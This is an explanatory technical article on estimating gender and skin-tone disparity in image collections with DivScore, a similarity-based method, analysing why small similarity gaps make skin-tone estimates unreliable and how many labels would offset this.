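# Why similarity between image embeddings separates gender better than skin tone, and what this does to disparity estimates

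## Estimating the make-up of an image collection from similarity

A diversity audit of an image collection measures what share of the people pictured belong to each social group, such as women and men, or people with darker and lighter skin. Researchers audit search results and, more recently, the output of image generators. Image collections rarely record these groups, so someone usually has to look at the pictures and count. Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, proposed avoiding most of this work by labelling a few dozen images by hand, then estimating the make-up of the whole collection from how closely its images resemble the labelled ones. Their method worked well for gender but much less well for skin tone.

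### Counting people nobody has labelled

Their example is an image search for "CEO" whose top 100 results showed 11 women and 89 men. Gender is the *protected attribute* here, the characteristic the audit uses to divide people into groups. *Disparity* is the share of group 0 in the collection minus the share of group 1. With women as group 0, the CEO search has a disparity of 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78. The disparity would be −1 for a collection of only men, 1 for only women, and 0 for an even split.

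Zero disparity means equal numbers of women and men, which is a different standard from matching the real workforce. Celis and Keswani (2019) report in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* that 28% of US chief executives are women. That share corresponds to a disparity of −0.44, so the search results were lopsided by either standard.

The example is historical. Keswani and Celis date the count to 2019, but Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson had already reported 11% women in a study of occupational image searches, which the University of Washington (2015) says were run in July 2013. In 2022, Feng and Shah reported in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* that the plain query's results were no longer skewed. According to the University of Washington, this means that the ratio of men to women matched current statistics on the occupation. The query "CEO United States" still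 returned almost only men.

An auditor can't safely guess the make-up of the next collection either. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, raters counted 9.3% women in pictures of adult critical-care doctors generated by Midjourney 6.0 and 78.3% in those generated by DALL-E 3, while women make up 27.3% of attending physicians in that specialty. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that 64% of the search-engine pictures showed men, while the profession is 71 to 73% male, so the pictures overrepresented women.

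So the make-up of a collection has to be measured, which requires labels for sensitive attributes. Companies often lack these labels even for their own customers. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) point to laws that forbid collecting such data in some domains, the principle of holding as little personal data as possible, and fear of bad press. Web images lack labels because they come from many different sites and nobody attached the information.

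Paying people to label images works up to a point. Celis and Keswani gathered the top 100 Google results for 96 occupations and paid about 620 online workers for three judgements per image. Only about 61% of the images were labelled male or female. The rest showed no suitable person, or the workers could not decide or did not agree. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues paid 6,392 coders to label the faces in the top 100 results for 3,495 social categories.

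Feng and Shah paid 50 cents for 50 images and had three workers label each, or 3 cents an image. At that rate, labeling the 349,500 Google images of Guilbeault and colleagues would cost about $10,500, which a research group might be able to afford once. The main burden is repeating the work, since search results change and every new collection needs its own labels. People also agree more readily on some attributes than others. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, raters of 1,200 generated pictures of hospital executives disagreed about gender once and about ethnicity 176 times.

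Software that classifies faces would cost even less, but it has done poorly in some tests. Feng and Shah compared five gender-detection services with human labels and found only one acceptable, and a pretrained classifier got about 30% of genders wrong on Celis and Keswani's occupation images. These tests date from 2022 or before, so they are weak evidence about current classifiers. Keswani and Celis looked for another method because a pretrained model may carry biases from its training, and training a new one usually takes a large labelled dataset, which the auditor may not have.

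### Turning images into directions

Their algorithm, DivScore, computes the similarity between two images in two stages. First, an *encoder*, a neural network already trained for another purpose, turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the image in all later comparisons. Keswani and Celis used VGG-16, which had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. They took the 4,096 numbers in the network's last fully connected layer and compressed them to 300 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

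The second stage compares two embeddings, x and y, by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out, and Celis and Keswani preferred the measure to ordinary distance for that reason, because their images might come from different sources. (Keswani and Celis add 1 to every cosine to keep the scores from going negative. DivScore uses only differences between scores, so the added 1 cancels.)

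Two portraits can have a high cosine similarity because they share a grey backdrop or a camera angle, so the score alone doesn't show why they are alike. Celis and Keswani encountered this problem when they tested algorithms that select images with varied embeddings. Such algorithms can return a wide range of backgrounds and body positions without balancing the genders. An auditor can therefore learn very little about which group a person belongs to from a single comparison, so DivScore relies on averages over many.

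### DivScore step by step

The labelled images form the *control set*, which Keswani and Celis usually split evenly between the two groups. In their main experiments it contained 50 images. Suppose the attribute is gender, and half the images show women (group 0) and half show men (group 1). The auditor then does the following.

1. Average the similarity of all pairs within the women's half, leaving out each image's comparison with itself. Call the result u₀. The same average within the men's half is u₁.
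2. Average the similarity of all pairs that take one image from each half. Call this *l*.
3. Compare every image in the unlabelled collection with every image in the women's half and average the results to get a₀. The same comparison with the men's half gives a₁.
4. Rescale both: s₀ = (a₀ − *l*) / (u₀ − *l*) and s₁ = (a₁ − *l*) / (u₁ − *l*).
5. Subtract. The estimate of disparity is s₀ − s₁.

Most of the cleverness is in the rescaling. A collection made up entirely of women should score about u₀ against the women's half, since it is just more images of the same kind. A collection entirely of men should score about *l*. A mixed collection falls between the two in proportion to its mix, so if p is the share of women,

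a₀ = p·u₀ + (1 − p)·*l*

Solving this for p gives the formula for s₀ in step 4. So s₀ estimates the share of women and, by the same reasoning, s₁ estimates the share of men.

The CEO search can serve as an example again, with invented average similarities of 0.60 between control women, 0.50 between control men, and 0.20 for mixed pairs. For a collection with 11% women, the mixing formula gives a₀ = 0.11 × 0.60 + 0.89 × 0.20 = 0.244, and the equivalent sum for the men's half gives 0.467. An auditor would see only these two averages and the three from the control set.

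| Invented averages | Women's half | Men's half |
|---|---|---|
| Within the half (u₀, u₁) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Between the halves (*l*) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collection against the half (a₀, a₁) | 0.244 | 0.467 |
| After rescaling (s₀, s₁) | 0.044 / 0.40 = 0.11 | 0.267 / 0.30 = 0.89 |

The estimate is 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78, which is correct. Without step 4, the auditor would have got 0.244 − 0.467 = −0.223, which has the right sign but the wrong size. The sign can also be wrong. In a perfectly balanced collection, the same averages give a₀ = 0.40 and a₁ = 0.35, so the raw difference would indicate a surplus of women only because the control women look more alike than the control men. Rescaling each half by its own average removes this error.

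The example is exact because it uses expected values. Real averages come from a limited number of images, so they vary from sample to sample. The algorithm also doesn't require s₀ and s₁ to add up to 1, or the answer to lie between −1 and 1.

This correction is older than DivScore. Fabris and colleagues work in quantification, where the aim is to estimate what share of a set of cases belongs to a class, and identifying the individual cases matters less. One standard method corrects for a classifier's mistakes. It takes the share of people the classifier assigns to a group, subtracts the false positive rate (how often the classifier puts outsiders in the group), and divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share the classifier would assign to the group if the sample contained only members, and the false positive rate is the share it would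 assign if the sample contained none. u₀ and *l* play the same roles in DivScore, which applies the correction to an average similarity instead of a count.

### Two conditions

The reasoning above relies on the assumption that women in the collection are "more images of the same kind" as the control women. Keswani and Celis state this formally as a requirement that, within each group, embeddings follow the same distribution in the control set as in the collection. The groups' shares may differ between the control set and the collection, and generally will, since the collection's shares are what the auditor wants to know. Fabris and colleagues call this situation *prior probability shift*.

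Keswani and Celis give the example of full-body control photographs, which are no use for auditing portraits. Subtler mismatches matter too. Celis and Keswani used control sets in their earlier work on making search results more varied, and the sets used for occupations performed poorly on photographs of celebrities. They also warn against a visible age gap between the control images and the collection.

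Suppose, using the invented figures, that the women in a balanced collection have an average similarity of only 0.50 to the control women, perhaps because they are older, and that everything else stays the same. Then a₀ drops from 0.40 to 0.35, s₀ is 0.375 instead of 0.50, and the auditor reports a shortage of women that does not exist. Labelling more control images with the same mismatch would not correct the error.

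The method also needs pairs from the same group to be more alike, on average, than pairs from different groups. If they were not, u₀ and *l* would be equal and step 4 would divide by zero. The *similarity gap*, written γ, measures how well a given encoder and attribute meet this requirement:

γ = (average similarity of two images from the same group) − (average similarity of two images from different groups)

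Keswani and Celis define γ as a lower bound on this difference, but when they report measured values they use it for the difference itself. Their theory also assumes the same within-group average for both groups, a simplification that the algorithm drops by keeping u₀ and u₁ separate. In the invented example, the midpoint of u₀ and u₁ is 0.55, so γ = 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. This is about the gap they measured for gender, while the gap they measured for skin tone was 0.08.

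This requirement is mild, because the method works as long as the averages differ, even though many women may resemble particular men more than they resemble other women. But step 4 divides by roughly this difference, so when it is small, slight random variation in the averages causes a large error in the estimate.

### Why an auditor would want this

An auditor could instead draw a random sample from the collection, label it and report its disparity. Keswani and Celis tried this as a baseline and it did well, but they object to the labelling needed to repeat it. Sampling 50 images for each of 96 occupation searches means labelling 4,800 images, and more whenever the results change. A single control set of 50 labelled images could in principle serve all 96 searches. If a search engine adds or drops a picture, the auditor adjusts two averages and needs no new labels. Keswani and Celis suggest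 that outsiders could run the control-set method as a browser plugin, without help from the company that owns the images.

But reusing a control set makes the first condition harder to meet. Women in the results for "nurse" and women in the results for "CEO" differ in dress and setting, so no single control set can match both exactly. Keswani and Celis had some evidence that the method works despite such differences. They sorted celebrity photographs into collections by facial attribute, such as wearing glasses, and used one control set for all of them. The gender estimates were close to the true values for almost every attribute, at least when they selected the control images by how well these separated the genders.

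DivScore's other advantage is that it returns one number per collection without labelling anyone in it. Fabris and colleagues count this as a main advantage of group-level estimates, because guesses about an individual's race or sex are open to misuse and are made without that person's consent. With DivScore, this protection depends on the auditor not running the same comparison on a single image, which would show which half of the control set that image resembles more. One of the baselines in Keswani and Celis's experiments assigned people to groups this way.

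## The gender and skin-tone results

Keswani and Celis needed photographs with group labels to check DivScore's estimates, so they used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of 1,270 portraits of parliamentarians from six countries. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had assembled it to study commercial gender classifiers. Each portrait is labeled male or female and has a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Because DivScore compares two groups, Keswani and Celis merged types 1 to 3 into a light-skinned group and types 4 to 6 into a dark-skinned one.

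### The test on parliamentarians

In each of 100 runs, Keswani and Celis randomly split the portraits into a set of 200 and a set of 1,070. They drew 50 control images at random from the smaller set and assembled collections of 500 images to audit from the larger one. They fixed the share of group 0 (women, or dark-skinned people) in these collections at values from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, so the true disparities ranged from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They then used the control images to estimate each collection's disparity.

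Besides evenly split control sets, they tried sets with the same mix as the collection under test, but these can contain few images of the smaller group. If 10% of a collection are women, a matching control set of 50 contains about five, and their average similarity is based on only 10 pairs. An evenly split set of 50 has 25 women, which gives 300 pairs.

Keswani and Celis used the VGG-16 embeddings and the similarity score described earlier. They compressed each embedding to 300 numbers and fitted this compression, which requires no labels, on all the images in the dataset.

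The test conditions favor DivScore because the control and test images came from a random split of one dataset. The women in the control set therefore differed from those in the test collection only by chance. The method's first condition, that each group looks the same in the control set and the test collection, held by design for both gender and skin tone. The photographs, network and number of labels were also the same for both attributes, so only how people were grouped differed.

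The method worked for gender. The average estimate was close to the true disparity in every collection, the standard errors were small, and balanced and proportional control sets gave similar results. Keswani and Celis give only one figure for the gender error, an upper bound of 0.5. That bound is loose, since an error of 0.5 in disparity misstates the share of women by 25 percentage points.

For skin tone, the average estimate was again close to the truth, but the standard errors were large. Keswani and Celis give no number for them in the text. They cut the axis of their plot at −1.5 and 1.5 to keep it readable, and some of the error bars extend beyond those limits, even though disparity can only range from −1 to 1.

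An accurate average over 100 control sets doesn't help an auditor much here, because an auditor who adopts DivScore to save labelling has only one. The error bars may also understate the uncertainty of a single estimate. If they show the standard error of an average over 100 runs, they are a tenth of the spread of the single runs, so one auditor's estimate would be ten times as uncertain as they suggest. Some researchers, though, use "standard error" loosely for the spread itself. Either way, a single random control set of 50 is too small for skin tone. A smaller one would be worse, since Keswani and Celis got more variable estimates from smaller control sets on evenly split collections.

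The researchers knew everyone's labels, so they could also compute the similarity gap directly. It was about 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone, and they attribute the larger skin-tone error to this difference. That fits the DivScore formula, which divides by roughly the gap. But the two values come from one dataset and one network, and have no error margins. They also don't explain why, with this network and measure, two portraits of dark-skinned people are barely more similar than a portrait of a dark-skinned person and one of a light-skinned person.

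### Two rival methods on the same portraits

Keswani and Celis compared DivScore with two other methods that use 50 labels. The simpler one, labelling a random sample, had low error for both gender and skin tone, as expected, because it doesn't use embeddings. With 50 images from an evenly split collection, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.14 for either attribute.

The other rival, *self-training*, uses the same embeddings and the same cosine similarity as DivScore, but it sorts the images one by one:

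1. For every unlabelled image, compute the average similarity to each half of the control set and take the difference.
2. Pick the five images with the largest differences in either direction, and assign each to the group it resembles more.
3. Add those five to the control set, with their new labels, and start again.
4. When no images remain, count the two groups and report the disparity.

For a collection of 500, this takes 100 rounds, and the computing time grows with the square of the collection's size. On skin tone, self-training had smaller standard errors than DivScore with random control sets, but its average estimate was further from the true value.

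Self-training is steady partly because it counts whole images, so its estimate always lies between −1 and 1 and no step divides by a small number. The counting probably also explains its bias. If the method puts a dark-skinned person in the light-skinned group, the mistake stays in the final count, and the image serves as a wrongly labelled example in later rounds. DivScore avoids this bias by correcting for the overlap between groups, but the correction makes its estimates much less steady when the gap is as small as 0.08.

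### The earlier study of 96 occupations

Celis and Keswani had already found different results for gender and skin tone in their image-selection study. For each of 96 occupations, they wanted 50 images showing a wider range of people than Google's top results did. Their algorithm scored each candidate by giving equal weight to its similarity to ten reference pictures of the occupation and its similarity to an image in a control set. It then took the best candidate for each control image in turn until it had 50. For their main results, the control set was 24 PPB portraits, half of them women and half of them dark-skinned.

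The gender measure was the share of *anti-stereotypical* images, which show women in occupations where most workers are men, or men in occupations where most workers are women. That share rose from 30% in Google's results to 45%. The share of dark-skinned people went from 16% to 17%.

| How the 50 images were chosen | Gender anti-stereotypical | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own top results | 30% | 16% |
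| Similarity to the occupation only | 35% | 13% |
| Similarity to occupation and control set | 45% | 17% |
| Similarity to the control set only | 48% | 15% |

Celis and Keswani attribute the poor skin-tone result to the pool of images, which contained few dark-skinned people for most occupations. On average, only about 10 of the 100 results for an occupation had a dark-skin label, but 25 would be needed to fill half of a 50-image selection. For 35 of the occupations, Google's results included no dark-skinned person of the anti-stereotypical gender. The researchers can't rule this explanation out, because they had to use the pool Google supplied. There is also some direct evidence that similarity responded to skin tone, since more dark-skinned people appeared in the selection when the researchers put more in the control set.

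The last row of the table is harder to explain by a shortage of dark-skinned images. In that row, the algorithm ignored the occupation and picked the same 50 images every time, apparently from the whole pool. A pool of up to 9,600 images with 10% labelled dark-skinned has roughly 960 candidates to fill 25 of the 50 places. Yet only 15% of the selection was dark-skinned, close to the 16% share among all images with a skin-tone label. Celis and Keswani write that a heavier weight on the control set can bring in more dark-skinned people, but the heaviest possible weight did not do so here.

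The gender result is also weaker than it looks. Men are the majority in 52 of the 96 occupations and women in the other 44. An algorithm that returned only pictures of men would have an anti-stereotypical share of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, for an average of 46%. The share can therefore rise just because the selection depends less on the occupation. The actual selections averaged 35% women, below both the 45% in Google's results and the 50% in the control set.

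The same algorithm without a control set is a better baseline than Google's results, because Google ranks images by other means. Against that baseline, the anti-stereotypical share rose from 35% to 45% and the dark-skinned share from 13% to 17%. Both shares grew by about 30% in relative terms, so the contrast between gender and skin tone mostly disappears. According to a later paper, *Generalized People Diversity* (2024), general visual similarity of the ImageNet kind fails to produce variety in either gender expression or skin tone.

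The occupations study is therefore weak evidence that similarity captures gender better than skin tone. The PPB test is much stronger evidence because Keswani and Celis set the group shares themselves, up to collections of only dark-skinned people, and gave each balanced control set 25 images from each group. A shortage of dark-skinned people cannot have caused the large errors in that test.

### An older network, and no repetition

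Both studies used VGG-16, a 2014 network design, with the same compression method and similarity measure, so where their results agree, they are not independent confirmation of each other. Celis and Keswani mention that other networks could replace VGG-16, including one built for face recognition.

No published work appears to repeat the 0.35 and 0.08 measurement on a current encoder. The closest is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which computes the same kind of gap by race and skin tone with two newer encoders. However, it uses generated images, makes no comparison with gender, and does not estimate disparity. Researchers still compare unlabelled images with labelled portraits. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes matching generated people to photographs of real people who had stated their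 own race and gender, but it does not measure a similarity gap for skin tone.

*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) examined other ImageNet networks and reports that they encoded age strongly and race less strongly. Gender showed up only in the more complex networks, and only for middle-aged people. If this holds widely, the large gender gap on PPB may be partly due to the particular network or the portraits, so an auditor shouldn't assume that another encoder would show it.

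One outside study has tested the gender result, though still with VGG-16. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. They then ran DivScore, which they call "Diversity", on batches of 400 faces, using celebrity photographs as control images. They did not test skin tone.

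| Faces from | True share of women | DivScore's estimate | True disparity | Estimated disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.284 | 0.100 |
| StyleSwin | 0.656 | 0.562 | 0.312 | 0.124 |

DivScore got the direction of the disparity right but estimated less than half of its size. When Teo and colleagues divided the faces by whether their hair was black, the estimates were again too close to an even split, at 0.582 instead of 0.643 for StyleGAN2 and 0.608 instead of 0.668 for StyleSwin. Random variation doesn't explain these errors, because the 95% intervals exclude the true shares in all four cases.

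This failure differs from the one on PPB, where the skin-tone estimates varied widely but were right on average. Teo and colleagues attribute it to methods that ignore a classifier's mistakes. That explanation fits DivScore poorly, because its rescaling step is meant to correct for overlap between the groups. A mismatch between the images seems at least as likely a cause. The control set consisted of real photographs and the collection consisted of generated faces, so the women in one may not have been "more images of the same kind" as the women in the other. If so, the small gender errors on PPB depended partly on drawing the control images and the collection from the same set of portraits, which an auditor of web images usually cannot do.

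## How the similarity gap sets the error of the estimate

Keswani and Celis attribute the large skin-tone errors to the small similarity gap, but they don't calculate how much a smaller gap increases the error or how many extra labels would offset the increase. Some geometry gives approximate answers to both questions.

### The gap as a distance between group means

We first scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so this changes no similarity score, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is now their dot product, x · y. Let m₀ and m₁ be the *group means*, the averages of the scaled embeddings in group 0 and group 1.

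If x and y are independent draws, the average of x · y is the dot product of their averages. The three control-set averages in DivScore therefore have simple expected values:

u₀ = m₀ · m₀ = ‖m₀‖²

u₁ = m₁ · m₁ = ‖m₁‖²

*l* = m₀ · m₁

The gap is the midpoint of u₀ and u₁ minus *l*, which gives

γ = ½(‖m₀‖² + ‖m₁‖²) − m₀ · m₁ = ½‖m₀ − m₁‖²

So the similarity gap γ is half the squared distance between the group means. Keswani and Celis do not state this identity, but statisticians know its general form well. In *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008) use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They measure the difference between the samples by the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which equals 2γ when the similarity is a cosine.

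The published similarity gaps of 0.35 for gender and 0.08 for skin tone correspond to squared distances between group means of 0.70 and 0.16, or distances of 0.84 and 0.40. The skin-tone gap is 4.4 times smaller than the gender gap, but the skin-tone means are only a little less than half as far apart as the gender means.

Same-group pairs are more alike on average under any grouping whose means differ, because the squared distance between those means is positive. The method's second condition is therefore nearly always technically met, but the error of the estimate depends on the size of the similarity gap.

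The identity also shows that average cosine similarity depends only on where the centres of the groups lie. If the portraits of dark-skinned people formed two clusters, one on either side of the light-skinned cluster, and the two skin-tone groups had the same mean, γ would be 0 even though a simple rule could sort the portraits perfectly. Gretton and colleagues avoid this problem by using other similarity measures, such as one that falls off with distance along a bell curve, which can distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

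### The offset and the cost of removing it

A collection in which group 0 has share p has the average embedding p·m₀ + (1 − p)·m₁. The unscaled score, a₀ − a₁, is the dot product of this average with m₀ − m₁. Writing D for the disparity, so that p = (1 + D)/2, and multiplying out gives

a₀ − a₁ = γ·D + b, where b = ½(‖m₀‖² − ‖m₁‖²)

The score rises linearly with the disparity, with slope γ and intercept b. In the invented CEO example, γ is 0.35, the disparity is −0.78, and b is (0.60 − 0.50)/2 = 0.05. The score is therefore 0.35 × (−0.78) + 0.05 = −0.223, the same raw difference as before.

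The offset b appears when one group is more compact than the other. For embeddings of length 1, the average squared distance from the group mean m is 1 − ‖m‖², so a more compact group has a longer mean. An auditor who divided the raw score by γ and ignored an offset of 0.05 would overstate the disparity by 0.14 with the gender gap and by 0.63 with the skin-tone gap, which would make a balanced collection seem to be 81% group 0.

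DivScore removes the offset by dividing the two halves' scores by different numbers. In terms of γ and b, its denominators are

u₀ − *l* = γ + b

u₁ − *l* = γ − b

The numerators are p(γ + b) and (1 − p)(γ − b), so the offset cancels and only the shares remain. But the two denominators always sum to 2γ, which is 0.70 for gender and only 0.16 for skin tone. If one group is more compact, the other group's denominator is the smaller part of that sum.

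The next table shows how this can change s₁, the estimated share of group 1, in a balanced collection. It uses the published gaps and the invented offset of 0.05 for both attributes, since Keswani and Celis don't report the real offsets. In the last row, the 25 control images of group 0 happen to resemble group 1 slightly more than usual, which makes *l* too high by 0.02.

| | Gender | Skin tone |
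|---|---|---|
| Gap γ | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| u₀ − *l* | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| u₁ − *l* | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| s₁ with correct averages | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s₁ with *l* too high by 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.50 |

The same small chance error shifts the estimated gender share by 4 percentage points and makes the estimated skin-tone share −50%. Such errors can push a DivScore estimate outside the possible range of −1 to 1. If b were as large as γ, one denominator would be zero even with an unlimited control set, although the group means would still differ.

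Part of this instability arises because DivScore leaves out each image's comparison with itself. This choice is sensible because these comparisons always score 1 and, with 25 images per half, would inflate u₀ and u₁ by up to 0.04 each. But if they were included, the two denominators would sum to the squared distance between two actual points, which can't fall below zero. Gretton and colleagues describe both versions, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the one without self-comparisons as the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance.

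Including the self-comparisons would make DivScore's estimates steadier but pull them towards zero. If both groups are equally compact, it multiplies the estimated disparity by roughly γ/(γ + 0.04), which is 0.90 for gender and 0.67 for skin tone. An auditor would then report a skin-tone disparity of −0.60 as about −0.40. Because the gap for skin tone is so small, 25 images per half give an estimate that is either unsteady or noticeably biased.

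### What the 2021 theorem guarantees

Keswani and Celis prove a bound on the error. Let N be the number of images in the collection, n the number in the control set, and μ_same and μ_diff the average similarities of same-group and different-group pairs. Their theory leaves out the offset, and with probability of about 0.9, (a₀ − a₁)/γ then differs from the true disparity by at most

δ · (μ_same + μ_diff)/γ, where δ = √(6 ln(20N) / (n · min(μ_diff, γ)))

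For 500 images and 50 controls, δ is 1.78 for gender and 3.72 for skin tone. The similarity measure adds 1 to every cosine, so μ_same + μ_diff is about 2 if the cosines average close to 0. The bound is then about 10 for gender and 93 for skin tone. Keswani and Celis give a bound of 5 for gender, which would fit a sum of about 1.

None of these bounds is informative, because disparity runs from −1 to 1, so no estimate in that range can be off by more than 2. The bound shrinks with the square root of the control set's size. Auditing a collection of 500 images with a bound of 0.1 would take a control set of about 520,000 labelled images for gender and 43 million for skin tone.

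In practice, the average gender estimates were wrong by at most 0.5. The bound is much larger partly because the proof requires every image in the collection to have nearly its expected similarity to both halves of the control set. This requirement also makes the bound about 12% worse when the collection grows from 500 images to 5,000. DivScore needs only the average over the collection to be right. Individual deviations largely cancel in that average, so a larger collection makes it steadier.

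The proof also scales the error with μ_same + μ_diff. Most of this sum comes from the added 1s, even though they cancel in the estimate itself. The proof uses only the average similarities, not how much similarity varies from image to image.

The theorem also overstates the difference between the attributes. Its bound is nine times larger for skin tone than for gender because γ appears twice, once under the square root. The second γ is barely necessary for the proof. If we replace min(μ_diff, γ) with μ_diff, and 20N with 40N to keep the probability at 0.9, the bounds become about 6 for gender and 27 for skin tone, a ratio of 4.4.

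The theorem is too optimistic in one respect, though, because it divides by the true gap, while an auditor has to estimate the denominators from the control set. It therefore doesn't account for the near-zero denominators that threaten the skin-tone estimates.

A newer error bound depends less strongly on the gap. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) studies methods that find the mixture of the labelled groups' means closest to the collection's average embedding. These methods allow only shares between 0 and 1. For two groups, the key quantity in the bound is γ, half the squared distance between the means.

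Converted to disparity, their bound is about 5.5 for gender and 11.5 for skin tone, again with 90% probability. Both values are still too large to reassure an auditor. But the bound grows only with 1/√γ, so it is 2.1 times larger for skin tone than for gender, compared with nine times in the 2021 theorem.

### The ratio estimator

Worst-case bounds say little about typical errors, so a formula for the variance is more useful here. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, derive one for a family of methods that they call ratio estimators. The auditor chooses any function g that gives each image a score, and estimates the share of group 0 as

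(average g in the collection − average g in labelled group 1) / (average g in labelled group 0 − average g in labelled group 1)

DivScore's s₀ has this form, with g as the similarity to the control set's group-0 half. Its s₁ is the same estimator with the groups swapped, so DivScore is the difference between two ratio estimators. The theory treats g as fixed in advance, but DivScore builds it from the same control images, so the results apply only approximately. If g is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the formula becomes adjusted count, the correction for misclassification described earlier. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes adjusted count as arguably the simplest way to correct a raw count when group shares change.

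Vaz and colleagues then trim the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. They need this step because a ratio whose denominator can come close to zero may have infinite variance. DivScore doesn't trim, so a few control sets with tiny denominators can dominate both the average and the error bars over 100 runs, and even the accurate skin-tone averages should be treated with some caution. Trimming s₀ and s₁ would keep every estimate between −1 and 1 but add some bias near the ends. For example, in a collection with no dark-skinned people, any error in a trimmed estimate of their share is an overestimate.

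When the unlabelled images far outnumber the labelled ones, the variance of the estimated share is approximately

(p²σ₀²/q₀ + (1 − p)²σ₁²/q₁) / (n·Δ²)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the scores within each group, q₀ and q₁ are the groups' shares of the control set, n is the number of labelled images, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average scores. Because Δ is squared, halving it while keeping σ₀ and σ₁ fixed quadruples the variance and doubles the standard error.

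The formula depends on Δ only through the *standardised separation*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores (Δ) divided by the spread within a group. For an evenly split control set of 50 and a balanced collection, the standard error of the disparity is about 0.28 if the standardised separation is 1, and 0.57 if it is 0.5. These errors are about 40% larger for a collection containing only one group.

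An auditor can estimate the terms in this formula from the control set and report a confidence interval, which DivScore doesn't provide. Vaz and colleagues tried this on five datasets with 300 labelled cases each. Their 95% intervals contained the true share at least 95% of the time in all but one scenario, where they contained it 94% of the time. The approximation would be less reliable with 50 labels and denominators close to zero.

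Applying a better formula to the same scores would not help much. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) compares a ratio estimator with maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood uses the full distribution of scores and, in large samples, has the lowest possible variance among unbiased methods. The calculation assumes unlimited labelled data, 100 unlabelled cases and a true share of 20%. The second column gives the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other.

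| Standardised separation | Chance of scoring higher | Standard error of share, ratio estimator | Standard error of share, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.204 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.402 | 0.400 |

Halving the separation from 4 to 2 raises the ratio estimator's error by about a third, while halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 nearly doubles the error. Maximum likelihood has a visible advantage only when the groups are well separated. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, similarly report that their newer method becomes more precise than existing ones as the underlying classifier gets better at telling the classes apart. For skin tone, an auditor would gain more from a better score than from a better way of averaging the existing one.

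Adding unlabelled images doesn't solve the problem either, although an auditor of web images can collect them almost for free. Vaz and colleagues prove that no method's worst-case squared error can shrink faster than the larger of 1/(number of labelled images) and 1/(number of unlabelled images). *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes error bounds that likewise depend on the smaller of the two samples. With 50 labelled images and a standardised separation of 1 or less, increasing the number of unlabelled images from 500 to 50,000 would reduce the standard error by only 5 or 6%.

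### How many more labels skin tone needs

The similarity gap for gender is 4.4 times the gap for skin tone. How much the smaller gap increases the error depends on how the spread of the scores changes as the gap shrinks.

Take the score that subtracts an image's similarity to half 1 from its similarity to half 0. With accurate group means, this is x · (m₀ − m₁), which measures how far the image lies along the line joining the two means. The groups' average scores differ by ‖m₀ − m₁‖² = 2γ. If the embeddings in each group have a standard deviation of v along that line, the spread of the score is v·√(2γ). Dividing one by the other gives

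standardised separation = √(2γ)/v

In this case the spread shrinks along with the gap, which offsets part of the increase in error. The error grows with 1/√γ, as in Dussap and colleagues' bound, and is 2.1 times as large for skin tone as for gender. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the skin tone estimate needs 4.4 times as many labels to match the gender estimate's error.

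The spread doesn't shrink this way if it comes from features that affect an image's similarity to both halves, such as a plain backdrop. Suppose a collection happens to contain more plain backdrops than usual, which raises a₀ and a₁ by 0.01 each. If the denominators were equal, subtracting s₁ from s₀ would remove the effect. With the skin-tone denominators in the invented example, 0.13 and 0.03, the estimated disparity falls by 0.26. With the gender denominators, it falls by less than 0.01.

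If the offset is the same fraction of the gap for both attributes, the error from this shared variation is proportional to 1/γ. The error is then 4.4 times as large for skin tone as for gender, and matching the gender error requires about 19 (4.4²) times as many labels. Centring the embeddings can reduce the shared variation.

| | Spread shrinks with the gap | Spread stays the same |
|---|---|---|
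| Error grows with | 1/√γ | 1/γ |
| Skin-tone error compared with gender | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Labels needed for equal error | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| Labels needed to match 50 for gender | about 220 | about 960 |

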